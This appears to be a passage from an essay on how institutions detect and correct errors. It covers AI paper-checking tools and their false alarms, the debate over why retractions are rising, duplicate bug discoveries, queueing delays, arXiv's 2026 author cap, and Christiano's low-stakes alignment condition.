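Litvak did not measure how often the systems objected to something that was correct. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers to catch 66 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been valid criticisms of the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out.

False alarms are especially troublesome when few items contain errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 papers are flawed, and a screen flags 90% of the flawed papers and 2% of the sound ones. It will flag 90 flawed papers and 198 sound ones, so more than two thirds of its flags will be false alarms.

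The same screen is far more useful where errors are common:

| Flawed papers among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 4,000 (40%) | 3,600 | 120 | 97% |

An editor can't assume that a tool's precision in one field will carry over to another. Bianchi and colleagues measured 83.2% precision in 60 papers, each of which the checker had already flagged for at least one potentially serious mistake. In papers with fewer mistakes, a larger share of the flags could be wrong. The researchers also decided for themselves which flags were valid, so an outside check would be useful.

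A publisher can reduce false alarms by making the screen less strict, but it will then miss more errors. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS 120B, with 12 different sets of instructions. Under instructions to be extremely sceptical, the model missed few faulty proofs but rejected more sound ones. Combining results from different instructions gave miss and false-alarm rates of 14% each. If 100 of 10,000 papers were flawed, a screen with those rates would correctly flag 86 of them and wrongly flag 1,386 sound papers.

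An independent second check can help a great deal. Running another screen with the same accuracy on the 288 papers flagged in the original example would leave about 81 true alarms and four false ones. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes about sound papers, 99 false alarms remain. A person who looks up the cited source or repeats the calculation is less likely to share a model's misunderstanding, although reading the model's explanation first may influence their judgement.

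### Why retractions are rising

False alarms and missed errors make it hard to tell from correction counts alone whether work is getting worse. The longest argument about this concerns retractions. Daniele Fanelli, who studies scientific misconduct, offered four pieces of evidence in *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* (2013) to argue that retractions were rising mainly because journals had become better at policing fraud.

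Retractions grew by about 20% a year after 1980, but ordinary corrections did not grow as a share of published work. If scientists were becoming more careless or dishonest, minor errors should have increased too. More journals were also retracting articles, but the average number of retractions at each of those journals hardly changed. Allegations to the US Office of Research Integrity nearly doubled between 1994 and 2011, but the proportion of its investigations that found misconduct did not rise.

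Each of these has another possible explanation. Deliberate fraud could grow without an increase in honest mistakes. Fanelli acknowledged that misconduct might have spread to fields whose journals had never needed to retract anything, and that the research integrity office could process only a limited number of cases. His figures also end before paper mills dominated the retraction totals. Hindawi's first mass retraction averaged 32 articles per journal across 16 journals, which does not fit a steady number of retractions per journal.

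Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch still sees the increase as a good sign. He compared it to cancer screening when speaking to Bradford, because a disease seems rarer than it is if nobody looks for it. More people now look for fraud, and more articles are available online for them to check. Bradford also gives evidence that misconduct itself may be growing. Two reviews of earlier research put the average rate of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism at 1.97% in 2009 and 2.9% in 2021. The rise may be real, or the reviews may have drawn on studies that used different questions.

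Faster retractions could also reflect better policing. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) found in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* that journals took an average of 50 months to retract articles published up to 2002 but only 24 months for later ones. The comparison understates the average for later articles, because some retractions that would take five or ten years had not yet happened.

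The number of retractions alone cannot settle the argument. Suppose a journal's retraction rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

| | Before | If fraud has doubled | If coverage has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent articles | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Coverage | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Retraction rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fraudulent articles not retracted | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to search random samples of articles from every year in the same way, and test whether the search works equally well on old and new articles. If the share of articles with problems rises, fraud is probably growing. If the share stays level while journals retract more of them, policing is improving. Journals could also publish how many complaints they receive and what they decide, which would show whether they have become more willing to act.

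Bik, Casadevall and Fang came close to running this test in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016). They visually inspected 20,621 papers from 1995 to 2014 for duplicated images, using the same method throughout. Fewer than 2% of the papers published before 2003 had a problem, compared with 3.6% in 2003 and around 4% in most later years. They concluded that better detection could not be the only reason for the rise in retractions.

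Their data partly support Fanelli too. The share of papers with duplicated images changed little after 2003, but retractions kept rising, as they would if journals were catching more of a fairly constant problem. The earlier jump in duplication is harder to interpret. Image-editing software was becoming widespread, which made manipulation easier, but the lower resolution of pictures in older papers could also have hidden earlier cases. Duplicated images are only one form of fraud, so paper mills could have been growing even while the rate of duplication stayed constant.

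More recent audits also disagree. In the brain haemorrhage studies, the number of problem articles rose quickly from 2014 to 2017, then fell to about 25 a year while the field kept growing. In machine learning, Bianchi and colleagues found that the average number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when they checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't fully explain the increase. But they did not report precision by year, so more false alarms in newer papers could account for some of it. Most of these mistakes were minor and need not involve misconduct.

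The latest retraction figures are particularly unreliable evidence. *Mapping Academic Integrity* (2025) reports a retraction rate of 42.58 per 10,000 for articles published in 2022, compared with an average of 11.82 for 2000 to 2024. The rate is lower for articles published after 2022, but probably only because journals have not finished investigating them. The fall is therefore not evidence that fraud has declined or that policing has become weaker.

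### Whether corrections use up the errors

Correcting errors should make the next one harder to find if there are few, but it makes little difference if there are very many. Security researchers have tried to tell which is true of software by counting how often different people find the same fault. This is the two-checker method on a large scale, and frequent overlap suggests that few faults remain.

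In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of faults) from a private group of developers. For a given collection of faults, other people discovered under 1% within 90 days, about 5.7% within a year, and 40% over the full 14 years of data. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the underlying faults became public.

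Ablon and Bogart point out that little overlap could mean that there are many faults or that they are very hard to find. The private developers may also have used different methods and looked for different faults than researchers who publish what they find. That would reduce the overlap even if there were few faults, just as two checkers would find few of the same errors if one read the equations and the other read the references.

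Studies of public bug reports have found more overlap. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that 12.7% of the faults in their data had been found by more than one person. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android. For both products, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, announced that two mistakes had been found in *Taking Stock* after publication, and the revised version reached largely the same conclusions.

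AI seems to have made duplicate discoveries more common. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, part of a spring 2026 email discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. He added that the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way. Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as Greg KH (2026), said that different groups were reporting the same kernel faults within days of each other. Clemens Lang of Red Hat had also seen duplicates from separate groups that used AI.

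People who give similar instructions to similar models will probably find the same faults first, even if thousands of others exist. So much overlap is therefore better evidence that AI tools search in the same places than that few faults remain, which is the usual inference. Duplicates are also a reason to repair those faults quickly, since an attacker with the same tools may find them too.

Counts of published faults are no better a guide to how many remain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing had led to only 126 published CVE entries in VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026. Many findings were still unconfirmed or waiting for a patch. A drop in new entries could mean that few faults remain, or that maintainers are taking longer to process findings.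 Developers also introduce new faults as they add code.

A published paper's text normally stays the same, so it contains a fixed number of mistakes, and each good correction removes at least one. But if Bianchi and colleagues' checker detects real mistakes at the same rate as planted ones, fixing everything it found would still leave about 40% of the mistakes in place. Meanwhile, submissions to ICLR, one of the conferences they studied, grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026.

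Running the same checker again may not find the remaining errors. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs caught no additional planted errors. A publisher that kept rerunning GPT-5.5 could stop getting new findings while 29 of every 100 errors like these remained.

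## Where correction capacity runs out

Searching for errors more effectively creates more work for the people who decide how to handle them, write the repairs and get them to users, and these people can fall behind too. The table shows which stage fell behind first in each of the eight cases and what it mainly lacked.

| Case | Stage | Evidence | Main shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | Detection | About 11% of sources who found an error told the paper | Incentive |
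| Paper-mill articles | Decision, for known suspects | Journals had retracted 28.7% of them | Incentive |
| Invented references | Detection | Publishers had acted on 1.6% of affected papers before the audit came out | Incentive |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Detection | About 400 manuscripts needed expert readers | People |
| Court filings | Unclear | Nobody has audited ordinary filings, but the share of decisions with a fine has halved | Probably judges' time |
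| US vulnerability database | Triage | NIST analysed half of the new entries in spring 2026 | People |
| Software patches | Repair, then installation | curl had 24 vulnerabilities waiting for one release | People |
| AI product recalls | Detection for medical devices, repair for Waymo | No device report gave a location, and Waymo had no permanent fix for closed lanes | Usable data and a working fix |

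Later stages of correction can seem to work well only because few cases reach them. Newspapers received few correction requests and still granted hardly any. Better detection often reveals the next weak stage, as it did with the brain haemorrhage studies.

### Too few people or too little reason to act

Institutions can fall behind on corrections because they lack either the staff or the incentive to make them. How they respond to increased pressure can help show which is missing. Elsevier audited all of Heliyon only after Clarivate stopped indexing the journal, and NPR published far more corrections as soon as it adopted a stricter policy. Both could presumably have corrected more errors earlier.

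curl is the opposite case. Its lead developer was already spending almost all his days on security reports, so more pressure would probably have worn him out without producing more patches. NIST sharply increased its output in 2025 and still fell behind, although poor management had contributed to its backlog.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an explanation for the lack of incentive. In its model, a company's budget for checking depends on how much of the harm from an error the company would bear. If the harm falls on other people or appears years later, the budget shrinks, even if qualified checkers are available. A publisher loses little when a reader relies on an invented reference, but Elsevier stood to lose most of Heliyon's submissions.

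Penalties and indexing rules can work on a publisher that has money and staff, but they do little about a shortage of volunteers, which calls for funding, more helpers or fewer reports.

The shortage of people could also get worse. Catalini and colleagues argue that experts learn to check work by first doing routine work, so a company that automates the routine work stops training its future checkers. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence of fewer junior jobs, but it will take years to see whether that leads to fewer experts.

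### Why delays grow suddenly

An office can seem to be coping until shortly before it is overwhelmed. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

*average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)*

The table applies this to an office that can close 100 cases a month.

| New cases a month | Average time per case | Average number of open cases |
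|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 110 | Keeps growing | Grows by 10 a month |

Going from 95 new cases a month to 99 adds about 4% to the work but makes the average case take five times as long. A small increase in capacity at that point has a similarly large effect. If the office with 99 new cases a month could close 105 instead of 100, the average time would fall from a month to five days.

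Delays occur even below full capacity because cases arrive unevenly. Staff who are idle on Monday can't use that time to close cases that arrive on Friday.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the office handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that handling times vary randomly in a particular way, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The results are long-run averages, and an office running at 99% of capacity could take many years to settle at its average. Real offices don't meet most of these assumptions, so the exact numbers matter less than how steeply the delay rises.

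If 110 cases arrived each month and the office could handle only 100, the backlog would keep growing rather than settle at a long-run average. After a year it would have about 120 extra cases. If arrivals then fell to 95 a month, the office could clear only five old cases a month and would need two years to clear the backlog. A temporary surge can therefore delay corrections long after it ends.

Handling urgent cases first shortens their wait but makes ordinary cases wait longer. If both kinds take equally long to handle, the average delay stays the same. To reduce it, the office has to work faster, accept fewer cases or drop some.

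### What institutions do when they are full

The institutions in these cases have tried five main responses.

| Response | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rank cases and drop some | NIST's "not scheduled" entries | Some dropped cases turn out to be serious |
| Act in batches | Hindawi's central scoring of suspect articles | Individual authors get less attention |
| Limit intake | arXiv's cap on submissions | Good work has to wait along with bad |
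| Move the burden to the producer | Florida's rule that filers verify their citations | Some producers don't know how to check |
| Check by machine before release | Journals' screening of references | People have to review the false alarms |

Batch retraction is suited to errors that share a cause and can be found with a simple test. In October 2026 Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers at once because of tortured phrases, the odd synonyms that disguise copied text. Editors can look for the same kind of evidence in every paper. Batches would help much less with 100 unrelated mistakes in different experiments.

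Making producers responsible for checking their work is the fairest response in principle, because they gain from releasing it. But someone still has to confirm that they did the checking, or a careless author could falsely claim to have done it.

### arXiv's submission limit

arXiv, the world's largest preprint archive, has tried several of these responses. Since October 1, 2026, nobody may submit more than two new papers per calendar month or have more than three active submissions at a time. As theHigherGeometer noted, the count covers all subjects and includes rejected papers, but leaves out papers that a co-author submits. The limit of three active submissions dates from 2024.

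Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained arXiv's new limit on its blog. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went far beyond it. AI has made that limit much less clear. Monthly submissions to arXiv doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris called the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

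arXiv's moderators are volunteers who check whether a paper is a proper piece of research and belongs in its category. They do not referee it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers could wait days or weeks as a result. The queue formula suggests why a cap on the heaviest users might help everyone else, since even a small drop in arrivals can greatly shorten the wait when a system is nearly full.

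The archive had already tried narrower measures. In late 2025 it began taking computer science reviews and position papers only with proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review, The Decoder reported. In January 2026 it stopped accepting an academic email address alone from new authors, who now need an endorsement from an established author. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain clear evidence that they did not check an AI model's output.

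The ban takes more work to enforce than the cap, which a computer can enforce by counting, without anyone judging a paper or its author. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm each ban, and the author can appeal. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

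arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. The cap may still have prevented a larger increase, but it limits individuals rather than the total, so submissions can keep rising if more people use the archive.

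Submitters can also get around it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. A group that floods the archive with poor papers could presumably do the same.

Avasthi (2026) objects to the whole approach. She argues that arXiv now lets its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record, even though AI and automated laboratories can take a researcher from a question to a result in days. (She discloses that Claude organised her post from her own complaints and ideas.) The cap does hold back a productive scientist with three good papers in a month. But without it, those papers would wait behind everyone else's in a longer queue, so moderators' capacity would still limit how quickly papers appear.

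A stronger objection to a cap is that it can push work to places with no moderation. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts to arXiv. OpenAI put them on GitHub instead, where no moderator had to look at them first.

The cap should do little to delay corrections. Authors correct a preprint by posting a replacement, which falls under a separate rule. That rule limits authors to one replacement a week, but the limit applies only after the fifth version.

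Journals face a harder version of the same problem because their editors have to judge whether a paper's argument is sound. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, says AI gives articles "a kind of sheen" that makes them sound better, "but the underlying argument isn't quite there" (Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026)). Editors used to be able to spot some weak papers early by their clumsy writing. An editor can still quickly reject a paper that cites invented sources, as Alison Johnston does, but has to read a well-written paper in full to find a flaw in its argument.

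### Can AI checkers keep up with AI writers?

If AI makes writing easier, it should make checking easier too, so the number of checkers could grow with the number of writers. The best evidence for this comes from errors with a clear test. Topaz's small team, for example, screened 97 million references almost entirely with software. Lean can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification", where checking an answer takes much less work than fully understanding it.

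AI also helps with some later work. PHP's security team uses it to test and group reports, and AI systems can propose patches. The argument is largely right for detection and for parts of triage and repair.

Using AI to check AI works less well when the checker has to use judgement, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues warn that it can then create false confidence.

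Even perfect detection would leave much of the delay in place. The table divides the time from release to repair in four earlier cases.

| Error | Release to repair | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|
| False Poilievre quotation | 17 days | 1 day (6%) |
| Waymo's school bus fault | 89 days | 33 days (37%) |
| CorMedix opinion | 50 days | 22 days (44%) |
| Invented references in the DARU article | Not repaired after nearly a year | 11 days at most (about 3%) |

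A checker that found these errors immediately after release could have saved at most the time in the last column. These cases are atypical because someone noticed each error fairly soon. Many other errors are never noticed, and an AI checker could lead to corrections that would otherwise not happen.

Detection tools can also add work at the decision stage. At arXiv, a quality-assurance tool or a moderator flags suspicious papers, which the archive holds for review. CERN Courier reports that rejection rates have climbed but the number of held papers has climbed faster. arXiv's Steinn Sigurðsson says these cases put "a major strain" on staff and volunteers.

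Fair hearings take time that AI can't easily shorten. A judge has to let a lawyer explain a false citation, and a journal should let authors answer an accusation before it retracts their paper. A chatbot could draft the reply in minutes, but the authors may need weeks to find old data, consult former colleagues or get legal advice. An editor who shortened this period would close cases faster but would probably also retract more papers that are sound.

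Still more people must install each correction. Six days after PHP's emergency release, owners had patched only about a quarter of PHP services. A hospital may also need to test a corrected device before using it on patients.

Institutions could automate some decisions that are easy to reverse. For example, a journal's software could add a note to an article saying that it could not find a cited source, then remove the note if the authors supplied a link. The note would warn readers without accusing anyone of misconduct, and editors could save full hearings for possible retractions.

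AI checkers would help most if authors used them before releasing their work. When an author removes an invented reference from a draft, it never needs a complaint, an editor's decision or a published notice.

### When correction afterwards is enough

Checking everything before release would be wasteful if most errors did little harm and people soon fixed them. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), sets out a condition for this in *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, and what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

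Christiano also gives a mathematical version. Let *ρ* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions before the system can learn from a given one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within a constant multiple of

*ρ × k × √T*

With 100 times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the maximum average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Researchers can prove limits like this for some simple kinds of training. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but does not prove it.

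The product *ρk* is roughly the damage that can build up before a correction takes effect. If this damage is large compared with everything at stake, good average behaviour later does little to make up for it.

Christiano was writing about training AI, but the condition is also useful for publishers and software makers. Because *k* counts decisions rather than days, AI can increase it even if corrections take no longer. A publisher that triples its output and still needs a month to correct an error will release three times as many items in that month.

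The condition also requires a system to learn from its errors. If a newspaper corrects one false quotation but lets reporters keep using AI in the same way, its next article is no less likely to contain a similar error.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano warns that even if no single decision does much harm, a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

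Catalini and colleagues' model adds the cost of finding out whether something is wrong:

*cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience*

Waiting time adds to the cost of checking because someone remains responsible for the result until they learn whether it was right. A programmer may learn of a mistake within milliseconds, while an investor can wait years to learn whether a company was a good choice. A more experienced expert can judge sooner but costs more. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time needed but triples the wage, the cost of checking rises by half.

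A company will check its work only if this cost is below its budget. Otherwise it may release the work unchecked or check only a sample. The formula is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues did not measure these costs at real companies. But it helps explain why correcting errors after release suits some kinds of work better than others.

Invented references in medical papers come close to meeting both conditions. A single one usually does little harm, and anyone can look it up in seconds. Correction after publication should therefore be enough for most papers, but it hasn't been, because publishers had acted on few of the affected papers when Topaz's team checked. If nobody corrects the references or learns from them, the delay never ends, and easy checking doesn't help.

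Reviews that guide medical treatment are an exception, since many small errors could add up to bad advice. Journals should check the references in these reviews before publication. For other papers, a better incentive may be enough. For instance, an index could stop listing journals that ignore reports of nonexistent sources, much as Clarivate did with Heliyon over other problems.

The PHP fault met neither condition. A single break-in could expose medical records permanently, since patching the fault afterward would not make them private again, and the same fault was on millions of servers. Checking took about two years to get from the first signs of trouble to proof of the danger. The project also had a limited budget for checking, while website owners and users bore most of the risk.

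Code like this needs thorough audits before release, paid for at least partly by the companies that depend on it. Website owners can also limit the damage from faults the auditors miss. Keeping medical records on a separate, well-protected system reduces the harm from a single break-in, and automatic updates apply patches sooner, though they would spread a faulty patch just as quickly.
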